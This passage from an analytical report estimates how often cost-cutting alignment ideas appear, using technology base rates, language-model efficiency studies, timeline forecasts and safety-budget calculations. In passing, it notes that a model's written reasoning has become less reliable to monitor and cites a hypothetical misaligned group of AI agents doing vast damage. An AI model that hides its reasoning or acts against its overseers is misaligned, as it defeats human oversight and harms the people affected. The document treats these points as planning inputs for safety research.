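A large jump is also a much bigger event than a cost-changing idea. If the cost of some safety measure had been falling by 20 per cent a year, a tenfold saving would put it only about ten years ahead of its trend. The same saving would be worth a hundred years if the cost had been falling by just 2.3 per cent a year. And AI Impacts' rate is for a single trend, while alignment has several costs that an idea might cut, such as labelling, filtering and inspection. With ten such costs, the rate would rise from 0.001 a year to 0.01.

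AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) is stricter in another respect, because it excludes cases in which a quantity goes from zero to something, on the grounds that every new thing starts that way. The strict rule includes some of those cases, such as learning from human preferences, which AI Impacts' method might not have counted.

The same page reports only about five verified large jumps and calls their base rate "extremely low". By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than she had previously believed, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding examples as evidence that there were few, but a more systematic search turned up many that nobody had suggested. So even a single research group studying one class can change its estimate of the rate.

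Several of the ten events had little to do with new ideas. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a ship would be good. It ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suspects this had been possible for some time but not worth doing. Perhaps three of the ten (nuclear weapons, the superconductor and the bridge) depended on new science or theory.

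Jumps were most common in features that were not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, against 0.7 for the other 22. One explanation is that a quantity can jump when somebody first makes a serious effort to improve it. Few people were trying to lower the cost of alignment in 2016, but hundreds are now. If this explanation is right, large savings should become rarer, and the past rate overestimates the future one.

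However, Grace also noticed that progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be the first sign of a faster period, as when the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 kelvin in 1986 to about 125 by 1988. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump worth even ten years of progress.

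Some jumps happened when slow progress passed a threshold and became usable. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping. The first to do it, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Alignment ideas that became useful only once models improved may have produced jumps in much the same way. In that case, the date of the jump depends more on when models became good enough than on when someone had the idea.

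One critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make almost any change look gradual, even one that surprised people at the time. A few specialists may have watched European ships grow steadily larger, but nobody in Tokugawa Japan did. A safety planner is more like the specialists, and cares mostly about whether a saving comes early enough to use.

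### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies, including condoms, candles and spaceflight, from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology to try to avoid choosing them for their jumps. He judged, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 per cent of the list. If closer study confirmed a third of those 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

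To estimate a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology took to reach its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start, whichever was later. He left out printing, whose jump came in 1450. The waits for the other 11 technologies ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which makes the rate slightly over 1 per cent a year.

This rate covers only technologies that eventually jumped, so it is too high for technologies in general. Sempere allowed for this by multiplying the 1 per cent by a rough 10 per cent chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, which gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. Another way is to add in the years of the 38 technologies that had no big jump. If those had existed for 200 years each on average, there would be 11 jumps in about 8,600 years, or 0.13 per cent a year. For alignment, the 1 per cent may be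 the fairer figure if you accept that the field has already had a big jump.

Sempere's coding rests on his own judgement, and he admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. Others disputed it in detail:

- A critic who expects AI to advance gradually went through all 12 big jumps and more or less accepted five: nuclear weapons, printing, spaceflight, rockets and aluminium. That would leave 10 per cent of the list. The critic thought that petroleum use had soared simply because a better product replaced a worse one, and that radar improved quickly because governments spent so much on it.
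- Sempere's candidate for transistors was the MOSFET, the type in modern chips. Early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced, and another commenter pointed out that the growth in computing per dollar hardly changed when they appeared in 1959.
- Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that entries such as robotics contain many separate technologies, so most of them would include a jump even if jumps were very rare. Sempere split the list to check. Big jumps made up 24 per cent of both the broad entries and the narrow ones, though with only 12 in all, the split could easily have missed a real difference.
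- He may also have missed some. In 1976 public-key cryptography let strangers communicate secretly over a line that others were monitoring, which experts had not known to be possible. Sempere gave cryptography only a medium jump, for an older invention.

AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. That is close to the one-third that Sempere assumed, so his figures look reasonable as a rough guide, with errors in both directions. The cryptography example is most like the missing idea that some alignment researchers hope for, because it was a piece of mathematics that made a new kind of security possible.

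### One large advance in language models, or many small ones

Language modelling is a much closer comparison for alignment than ships or candles are. Its history covers the same years, and many of the same companies work on both. Researchers measure progress in language modelling by how much computing power training needs to reach a given level of performance, so a method that needs a tenth as much is a tenfold gain. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them using logarithms, which count each of two tenfold gains as half of a hundredfold gain.

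The leading estimates differ on how much the transformer, the most famous advance, contributed to progress in training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes about a fifth of that progress to it, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes nearly three quarters.

| | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
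|---|---|---|
| Method | Statistical fit to about 230 models | Training experiments on small models, extrapolated to large ones |
| Gain from the transformer | 7.2-fold (3.3 to 45.7) | 352-fold at 2023 scale |
| Total gain | 22,000-fold, 2014–2023 | 3,360-fold, 2012–2023 |
| Transformer's share of the logarithmic gain | 20% | 72% |

The shares come from dividing one logarithm by another:

$$\frac{\ln 7.2}{\ln 22{,}000}=0.20 \qquad \frac{\ln 352}{\ln 3{,}360}=0.72$$

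The studies disagree mostly because their estimates of how much the transformer saved differ, and the difference in their totals explains little. Using Ho and colleagues' 7.2 with the smaller total gives a share of 24 per cent, while using Gundlach and colleagues' 352 with the larger total gives 59 per cent.

Ho and colleagues assumed that a transformer lowers a model's avoidable error by the same proportion at every size. In their fit, this improvement is equivalent to using 6.6 times as much compute for a fairly large model and 7.2 times as much for one a thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage change with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves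 gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023.

Training budgets grew steadily over those years, so an advantage that grows with scale would look much like steady yearly progress. Ho and colleagues' model includes a yearly trend, which probably captured part of the transformer's contribution. They say that their method can't reliably judge individual innovations and that experiments are better for this.

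The weakness of the experiments is that their results have to be extrapolated a long way. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure assumes a training run roughly a million times bigger than those at the start of the fitted curves. Hardly anyone has tried to find the best settings for a very large LSTM, so the true gap between LSTMs and transformers could be smaller. Even so, when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, the transformer and one other advance still accounted for most of the progress. The transformer's real share is probably well above a fifth, but 72 per cent is far from certain.

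The second advance was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which researchers worked out in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its gain at 3.7-fold. Most of the other changes they tested each gave less than a twofold saving, and the savings overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes combined produced only a 7.9-fold improvement in the small models. Savings from alignment ideas might overlap too, so two tenfold savings might not combine into a hundredfold one.

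If we apply the saving tests from the counting rules to this history, Gundlach and colleagues' figures give one tenfold idea, the transformer, in 11 years, or 0.09 a year. At least three ideas reach twofold, including a design that uses only part of the network for each word, which gives at least 0.27 a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate puts the transformer below tenfold, so the strict count for this history, the closest reference class, is either one or zero depending on which estimate we use.

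The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever larger models, all of the same modern design. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Similarly, an old alignment idea that saves more on each larger model could look like a stream of new ideas. Counting each idea once avoids this mistake.

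Even this class leaves out alignment ideas. Gundlach and colleagues list constitutional AI, the method behind AI feedback, among the advances that make a model more useful without making its initial training more efficient. The history of language models can still suggest how often a young, well-funded area of AI produces a major advance.

### Turning a class into a prior

Tom Davidson had a harder version of this problem. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, estimates when AI will be able to do virtually any mental task as well as a person, which has never happened. As Epoch AI explains, he drew on four reference classes:

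- ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build
- technologies under development in 2020 that might transform society
- past technologies that did transform work and society
- well-known mathematical conjectures, and how long they took to resolve

Davidson used these classes to settle on a chance of success between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year of research. If research began in 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020, that range gives a chance of success by 2036 of between about 1 and 9 per cent. He calls the choice of classes highly subjective and expects other people to get different answers.

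For alignment, each class can supply the two numbers in a gamma prior, which are an assumed number of ideas and an assumed number of years. Gamma(1, 100), which assumes one idea in 100 years, is almost the same as the top of Davidson's range. The table gives the chance of at least one new idea in five years when each of three such priors is combined with the strict record.

| Prior | What it stands for | Chance from the prior alone | Chance after adding 2 ideas in ten years |
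|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 100) | Technologies that have had a big jump, at Sempere's 1% a year | 5% | 12% |
| Gamma(1, 20) | A compromise between older technologies and machine learning | 20% | 37% |
| Gamma(2, 10) | A fast field like language modelling, on a generous reading | 56% | 59% |

The first row uses Sempere's figure as given. The second isn't based on a particular history. Its rate of one idea in 20 years is roughly midway, in proportional terms, between one in 100 years and one in five. The third errs on the high side because it counts both of the main advances in Gundlach and colleagues' study, although one of them saved less than tenfold. It happens to match the strict alignment record, but basing it on that record would be a mistake because the same two ideas would then count twice.

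Forecasts of 12 and 59 per cent would justify quite different plans, yet both use the same alignment record. Changing the record matters less, since a third idea that met the strict rule would raise the middle forecast from 37 to 46 per cent.

The record gives some guidance on which prior to use. Before 2016, the chance of 2 or more ideas in ten years would have been 0.8 per cent under the first prior, 11 per cent under the second and 50 per cent under the third. A forecaster who gave all three equal weight then should now give about 70 per cent of the weight to the third and under 3 per cent to the first. The combined forecast would then be 52 per cent.

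That calculation is less reliable the more the events being compared differ. The slow prior may have failed because Sempere's big jumps are much larger than a tenfold saving, and in that case its failure isn't evidence that alignment is unusually productive. Including the two strict ideas also took judgments that could have gone the other way. This evidence is a good reason to give the slow prior less weight than the others, but not to rule it out.

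The number of years in a prior also reflects how much we trust the comparison. Gamma(1, 100) carries ten times as many years as the alignment record, so the record has little effect on it. Someone whose best starting guess is 1 per cent a year, but who has little confidence in it, could use Gamma(0.1, 10), which has the same average rate. After adding the record, the forecast for the next five years is 37 per cent, three times the forecast from Gamma(1, 100). Two people who choose the same reference class can therefore make very different forecasts.

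More years of data will bring the forecasts together only slowly. If the next ten years also produce 2 strict ideas, the three priors will give forecasts of 18, 45 and 60 per cent for the following five years. The choice between the two faster priors will matter less than it does now, but the slowest prior's forecast will still be less than a third of the highest.

For the strict count, 37 per cent is a defensible central figure, and anything from 12 to 59 per cent is reasonable. Sevilla and Erdil's rule, which uses no outside history, gives a higher figure of 70 per cent. The middle and lenient rules count smaller savings, so they would need priors with higher rates.

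### Whether past ideas resemble the ones still needed

These forecasts depend on alignment's own past being the best guide to its future. It may not be if the ideas people need next are of a different kind.

The two ideas on the strict list, preference comparisons and AI feedback, make it cheaper to get good behaviour that a person or a model can recognise. A safety case for a system far more capable than its overseers would need evidence about behaviour that nobody can judge directly. Neither idea supplies the missing parts of Jacob Pfau's safety case for debate. On this view, there have been no relevant ideas since 2016, and the two on the list are almost no guide to when one will arrive.

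In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage was modest in small models and would have been easy to underrate. They suggest that some methods might even do worse than the alternatives at small scale and better at large scale. The reverse is also possible, and Ho and colleagues mention that some improvements may become obsolete as models grow. An alignment method could also become more or less useful with scale, and reading a model's written reasoning has already become less reliable for OpenAI.

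There are also good reasons to think the past is relevant. Some improvements carry over to larger models. The changes researchers made to transformers after 2017 gave about the same advantage at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. Anthropic adopted safeguard classifiers because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was more dangerous than earlier models, and a safety case has to deal with a similar problem. AI feedback helps with the lack of human labels that worries Pfau. Many of the same people would be looking for the next ideas, with similar tools and in the same companies. Anyone who rejects this record as too different has even more reason to reject the histories of bridges and steamships.

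The disagreement is partly about what researchers have been doing since 2016. If they spent the decade looking for ideas that would work on far more capable systems and found none, the middle prior's rate falls to one idea in 30 years, and the chance of one in the next five is 14 per cent. If they were mostly working on other problems, the lack of such ideas is no reason to lower the forecast from the prior's 20 per cent. The truth is probably in between, since a few groups have worked on methods such as debate for years, while most of the effort has gone into current models.

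A less extreme position is that some of the ideas that make today's models cheaper to align will also work on far more capable ones. Counting only those ideas, the middle forecast falls from 37 per cent to 21 per cent if half carry over, and to 12 per cent if a quarter do. Nobody seems to have estimated this share for alignment. Developers could start by testing whether each listed method's saving shrinks, holds or grows across several generations of models, as Gundlach and colleagues did across models of different sizes.

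## What the rate means for planning safety investment

A company setting its safety budget today may hope that a new idea will soon make alignment cheaper. How much it can rely on this depends on how often such ideas arrive, how much each one cuts the cost, how long an idea takes to come into routine use, and the deadline by which the company's systems have to be safe enough. The rate at which ideas arrive is very uncertain, but for many plans the deadline matters more than the rate.

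### Whether an idea would be ready in time

Suppose the deadline is D years away and developers take L years to put a new idea into routine use. Only an idea that appears within the next D − L years will be ready. For a record of S ideas in ten years, the rule with one virtual success gives the chance of at least one such idea:

$$P(\text{in time}) = 1-\left(1+\frac{D-L}{10}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

If the lag is longer than the time to the deadline, the chance is zero.

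The four ideas in the middle count took between four months and five years to reach routine use, with an average of a little under two years. That average may be too low because slower ideas may not have reached routine use yet, so the examples here use a lag of two years. With a deadline three years away, an idea would therefore have to appear within the first year to be in routine use in time. Based on the strict count, the chance of that is 1 − 1.1⁻³, or 25 per cent.

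| Deadline | Time left for an idea to appear | Strict, 2 ideas | Middle, 4 ideas | Lenient, 8 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 1 year | 25% | 38% | 58% |
| 5 years | 3 years | 54% | 73% | 91% |
| 10 years | 8 years | 83% | 95% | over 99% |
| 20 years | 18 years | 95% | 99% | over 99% |

(The table treats the ten-year record as though it ended today, because it is too early to say which ideas from 2026 will count.)

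With a three-year deadline, raising the count from 2 to 8 increases the chance from 25 to 58 per cent. With a 20-year deadline, the chance is 95 per cent even if the count is only 2. Someone deciding whether to rely on new ideas therefore learns more by improving their estimate of the deadline than by settling whether safeguard classifiers pass the strict rule.

The strict percentages are somewhat high. With the compromise prior of one idea in 20 years, the chance is 9 per cent for a three-year deadline and 76 per cent for a 20-year one.

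Lags also vary, which matters when the deadline is short. If each future idea's lag is equally likely to match any of the four past cases (four months, one year, one year and five years), the chance for the three-year deadline rises to 37 per cent, because ideas with short lags can appear late and still be ready. If lags follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4.5 years, the estimate that allows for ideas still waiting, the chance falls to 21 per cent. For a 20-year deadline, the chance is between 94 and 96 per cent in every version.

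The formula covers only ideas that nobody has published yet. Others are already on their way into products, such as the combination of probe and filter from January 2026, alignment pretraining, and training-data filtering. A planner doesn't need a rate for these, because they can test each one and estimate how soon it could be ready. If the time left before the deadline is shorter than the lag, only these ideas can help.

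### How long is left

The deadline in this model is the date when AI systems become so capable that inadequate alignment could do irreversible harm. Nobody forecasts that date directly, so planners have to use forecasts of related milestones, which range from next year to the middle of the century.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

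For someone planning in December 2026, that deadline is about a year away. With a two-year lag, a new idea cannot be ready in time, whatever the rate. If every new idea took only four months, as safeguard classifiers did, the chance of at least one being ready in time would be 18 per cent on the strict count, 28 per cent on the middle count and 44 per cent on the lenient count.

The forecast is based mainly on a study by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that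 METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model at that time gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration the group now infers from METR's study. A plan that depends on one of these dates could be outdated within a quarter.

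Many people who worry about the same risks expect more time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a consensus that extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months, which is closer to the three-year case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the short forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between these data and the forecasts is growing.

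The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the longest deadlines. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, its median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, is 2047. Even arrival in 2039 would leave 11 years for an idea to appear, with an 89 per cent chance that one does under the strict rule.

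We have some reason to discount the later dates. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months of benchmark scores are weak evidence of how long the last obstacles will take, so this result is stronger evidence against a central estimate of 2050 than for one of 2027.

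A planner who is unsure of the deadline should average the chances and not the dates. Suppose someone gives a 40 per cent probability to a deadline in one year, 30 per cent to three years and 30 per cent to 20 years. The chance of a strict idea in time is

$$0.4\times 0 + 0.3\times 0.25 + 0.3\times 0.95 = 0.36$$

Putting the average deadline of 7.3 years into the formula gives 72 per cent, twice as much. The average is that long only because of the 20-year case, and extra time in that case doesn't help someone who turns out to have one year.

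In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks a plan has to work whether that happens in 2027 or later. For a safety budget, this means existing methods have to be enough for the 2027 deadline, but some of the money should go to research that could produce results later.

### What two more years would buy

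Delaying more capable models is one way to give ideas more time to arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants the time for, including more reliable operations, better understanding of what happens inside models, and longer testing. None of these requires a new idea, so the calculation here covers only part of a delay's possible value.

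For the strict count and a two-year lag, a delay changes the chance of an idea in time as follows:

| Deadline without a delay | No delay | One more year | Two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 years | 25% | 42% | 54% |
| 20 years | 95% | 96% | 96% |

If the deadline is three years away, two more years raise the chance that such an idea arrives and is adopted in time by about 30 percentage points. If it is 20 years away, they raise it by only one point. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, the first extra year doesn't raise that chance, because it only covers the rest of the adoption lag. The second year could therefore provide most of the benefit.

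With a three-year deadline, the two-year delay has the same effect as tripling the rate of new ideas. If the rate were proportional to effort, tripling it would take about 1,200 researchers in addition to the 600 that Stephen McAleese counted. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid people in its August trial, they would cost roughly $320 million a year. This would probably be much cheaper than a delay across the whole industry, but nobody could find and train 1,200 good alignment researchers quickly enough to matter within the one-year window.

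The table assumes that ideas keep arriving at the same rate during the delay. But some past ideas had to wait for better models, and a slowdown would lengthen such waits. If half of all ideas need models that the delay holds back, two extra years yield only one year's worth of ideas, and the chance rises from 25 to 42 per cent instead of 54. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Both could be true if current models can support many discoveries that nobody has made yet, and other discoveries need more capable models.

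Actual delays have been much shorter. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If that moved a three-year deadline back by six weeks, it would add about 2 percentage points to the strict chance. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

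Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might reach a dangerous level after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei asked for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company could continue other capabilities research during each wait, using people and older models.

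### The case against slowing down

A delay postpones the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, and a planner would have to weigh those deaths against the reduced chance of a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay these benefits and partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

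Competition also limits how far one company can delay the deadline, since the deadline depends on the fastest company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If a company with a three-month lead stops for two years and its rivals don't, the deadline moves back by three months at most, which raises the strict chance from 25 to 30 per cent. If all the American companies stopped together, they could delay it by six to 12 months, which would raise the chance to between 34 and 42 per cent. A longer delay would require China to slow down too.

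The prospects for a slowdown looked poor in September. According to the commentator Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz disputes how much this matters, because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and the United States has other ways to restrain China. He also complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely.

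Other objections concern trust. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, says the plan depends on a regulator but nobody has ensured that the regulator itself will behave well. He also says that regulating the leading companies lets them write the rules. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. It also quotes Amodei on an earlier delay. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

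These objections apply most strongly to long delays by one company or country, and less to a shared delay that outsiders can check, which is also the hardest kind to arrange. If the deadline is 20 years away, waiting for new ideas is not a reason to slow down, because they would very probably arrive anyway.

### Budgeting on an idea that may not come

Suppose the safety work that a company must finish within three years would cost $100 million with today's methods. The company budgets $50 million and relies on a new idea to halve the cost. Using the strict count, it would fall short three times in four. The middle count may suit this example better, since a twofold saving is enough to qualify, but the company would still fall short 62 per cent of the time.

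Those odds assume that the idea would halve the whole cost, which is optimistic. An idea that appears during the one-year window comes into use about halfway through the third year on average. If the company spends evenly, it has done five-sixths of the work by then, and halving the cost of the rest lowers the total only to about $92 million. There is only a 25 per cent chance of having an idea at all, so the average saving is about 2 per cent. With a 20-year deadline it is 34 per cent, because the idea would probably come early enough to cover most of the work. The company could put off the work until the idea is ready, but if no idea comes, it will lack the money and time to do the work without one.

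A saving may also apply to only part of the budget. If an idea affects a share q of the costs and cuts that share by a factor of f, the fraction of the bill that remains is

$$1-q+\frac{q}{f}$$

A tenfold saving on half of the budget still leaves 55 per cent of the bill, so a company that funded only half the work might fall short even if an idea passes the strict rule. For example, AI feedback at an eleventh of the price per label would only have halved Anthropic's original labelling bill.

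The gamble could still make sense, depending on how bad a shortfall would be. Funding only half the work saves $50 million for certain. If a shortfall has a 75 per cent chance, full funding is worth the extra money whenever a shortfall would cost more than 50 ÷ 0.75, or about $67 million. With a 20-year deadline, that threshold rises to about $1.1 billion. Amodei gives the example of a misaligned group of AI agents that might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year, far above either figure. Full funding would be justified if a shortfall raised the risk of such an event by even about one percentage point.

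That calculation is for society as a whole. A company has a reason to underfund safety work even when doing so is a bad gamble for everyone else, because it may not pay for most of the damage its systems cause and its rivals may be spending less.

A safer plan is to fund the full amount at the start and cut the budget if a cost-saving idea arrives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument that even if AI systems become as good at alignment research as the best human experts, developers could still fail by giving the work too little time, computing power, money or staff. He considers it unwise to count on easy problems, long timelines or a sustained global pause. It is also unwise for anyone with a three-year deadline to count on a new idea that halves the cost.

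If the money runs short anyway, a company can still reserve its most expensive safeguards for the actions where a mistake would be catastrophic, though these are hard to identify in advance. A safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive adds only about 10 per cent to the total cost if it covers 0.1 per cent of actions.

### Where extra money does most

A planner with money to spare can improve existing methods, look for new ideas, speed up adoption, or persuade developers to accept a higher cost for safety.

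Improving existing methods is the most predictable of these. Leike's team cut the time it took to align a model from about nine months to three by reusing code and data. Suppose similar engineering lowers the cost of safety work by 10 per cent a year. Over three years, the total cost falls by about 10 per cent, five times the average saving from waiting for a twofold idea. Over 20 years, it falls by 56 per cent, compared with 34 per cent from one twofold idea and 61 per cent from a tenfold idea. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and Carlsmith's worry about time applies here too, but engineering doesn't depend on a single event.

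Exploratory research aims to raise the rate of new ideas. At a known rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one idea in a year is 18.1 per cent. A rate 10 per cent higher makes it 19.7 per cent, a gain of 1.6 points. Faster adoption can do much more when the deadline is close:

| Change | Strict idea in time, 3-year deadline | Strict idea in time, 20-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 95% |
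| Rate 10% higher | 27% | 96% |
| Adoption lag of one year instead of two | 42% | 96% |
| Rate twice as high | 42% | 99% |

Raising the rate by 10 per cent has the same effect as giving ideas 10 per cent more time to appear. With a three-year deadline, the extra time is about five weeks. With a 20-year deadline, it is 1.8 years, which is nearly as long as the adoption lag. If the number of ideas is proportional to effort, raising the rate by 10 per cent would take about 60 more researchers, who would cost about $16 million a year at $150 an hour. With the three-year deadline, shortening the adoption lag by five weeks is the better investment if it costs less than hiring them.

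Speeding up adoption also brings existing ideas into use sooner, which new research cannot do. In the fastest past case, a single company invented the method and put it into its own product. A funder could try to copy that by paying engineers to test outside methods on leading models, if the companies agree. But the five-year wait for learning from human preferences was partly a wait for better language models, and funding adoption wouldn't have shortened that part much.

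The value of exploratory research also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the proportional model, 10 per cent more effort adds 0.4 strict ideas over 20 years. Under the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt expects in a mature field, it never adds more than 0.08, however long one waits:

$$2\times\log_{10} 1.1 = 0.083$$

With extra effort, researchers mostly find the same ideas sooner. That may be enough if the deadline is a few years away, since a few more months of work can make the difference in having an idea ready by then, but it is a poor return on decades of higher spending.

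Larger safety budgets are the remaining option. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can develop techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, which is what the ideas counted in this report do. They can also increase the loss that the developer will accept, and that doesn't have to wait for such an idea.

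We can compare the chance of a cost-saving idea with a certain increase in the safety budget. If safety grows with the logarithm of what the budget buys, every doubling adds the same amount of safety. A 25 per cent chance of halving the cost of alignment is then worth the same as a certain budget increase of 19 per cent, because 2 to the power of 0.25 is 1.19. A 25 per cent chance of a tenfold saving is worth a certain increase of 78 per cent. Both figures are too high for an idea that comes late or covers only part of the work. Persuading a developer to spend a fifth more on safety may therefore be worth more than a one-in-four chance that alignment costs half as much.

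The comparison works only if developers choose the measures that give the most safety for their cost. Redwood Research expects this when a careful developer is under pressure from competitors, or when safety-minded staff can bargain over what the company does. Redwood doesn't expect this when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the company will pay for whatever satisfies them. An idea could make real safety ten times cheaper and still have little effect if a law required some other measure. It may then be better to spend money persuading regulators to require the right measure.

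Whether a cheaper method improves safety also depends on how a company sets its safety budget. A company with a fixed budget can spend the savings on making its AI safer, but one that only has to meet a fixed standard can keep them. If it does, the method makes AI cheaper to develop without making it safer.

The choice also depends on timing. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that work on setting a field's direction and helping it grow is worth more when it comes early, while work on specific problems is often worth more later, when people understand them better. By that reasoning, someone with a 20-year deadline should train researchers and fund exploration now. With a deadline in 2027, it is already late, and most of the money should go to specific problems. Exploratory work left unfinished at that deadline might still be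 useful if AI systems could complete it afterwards and people had good reason to trust the results.

A company that takes the short forecasts seriously should first fully fund the safety work it needs to do with existing methods, then faster adoption of published ideas, and only then exploration. A foundation or government can reasonably put more into exploration. It isn't responsible for getting a particular model ready by a particular date, and its grants would be useful mainly if the deadline turns out to be 10 or 20 years away, when a useful new idea is likely even by the strict count.
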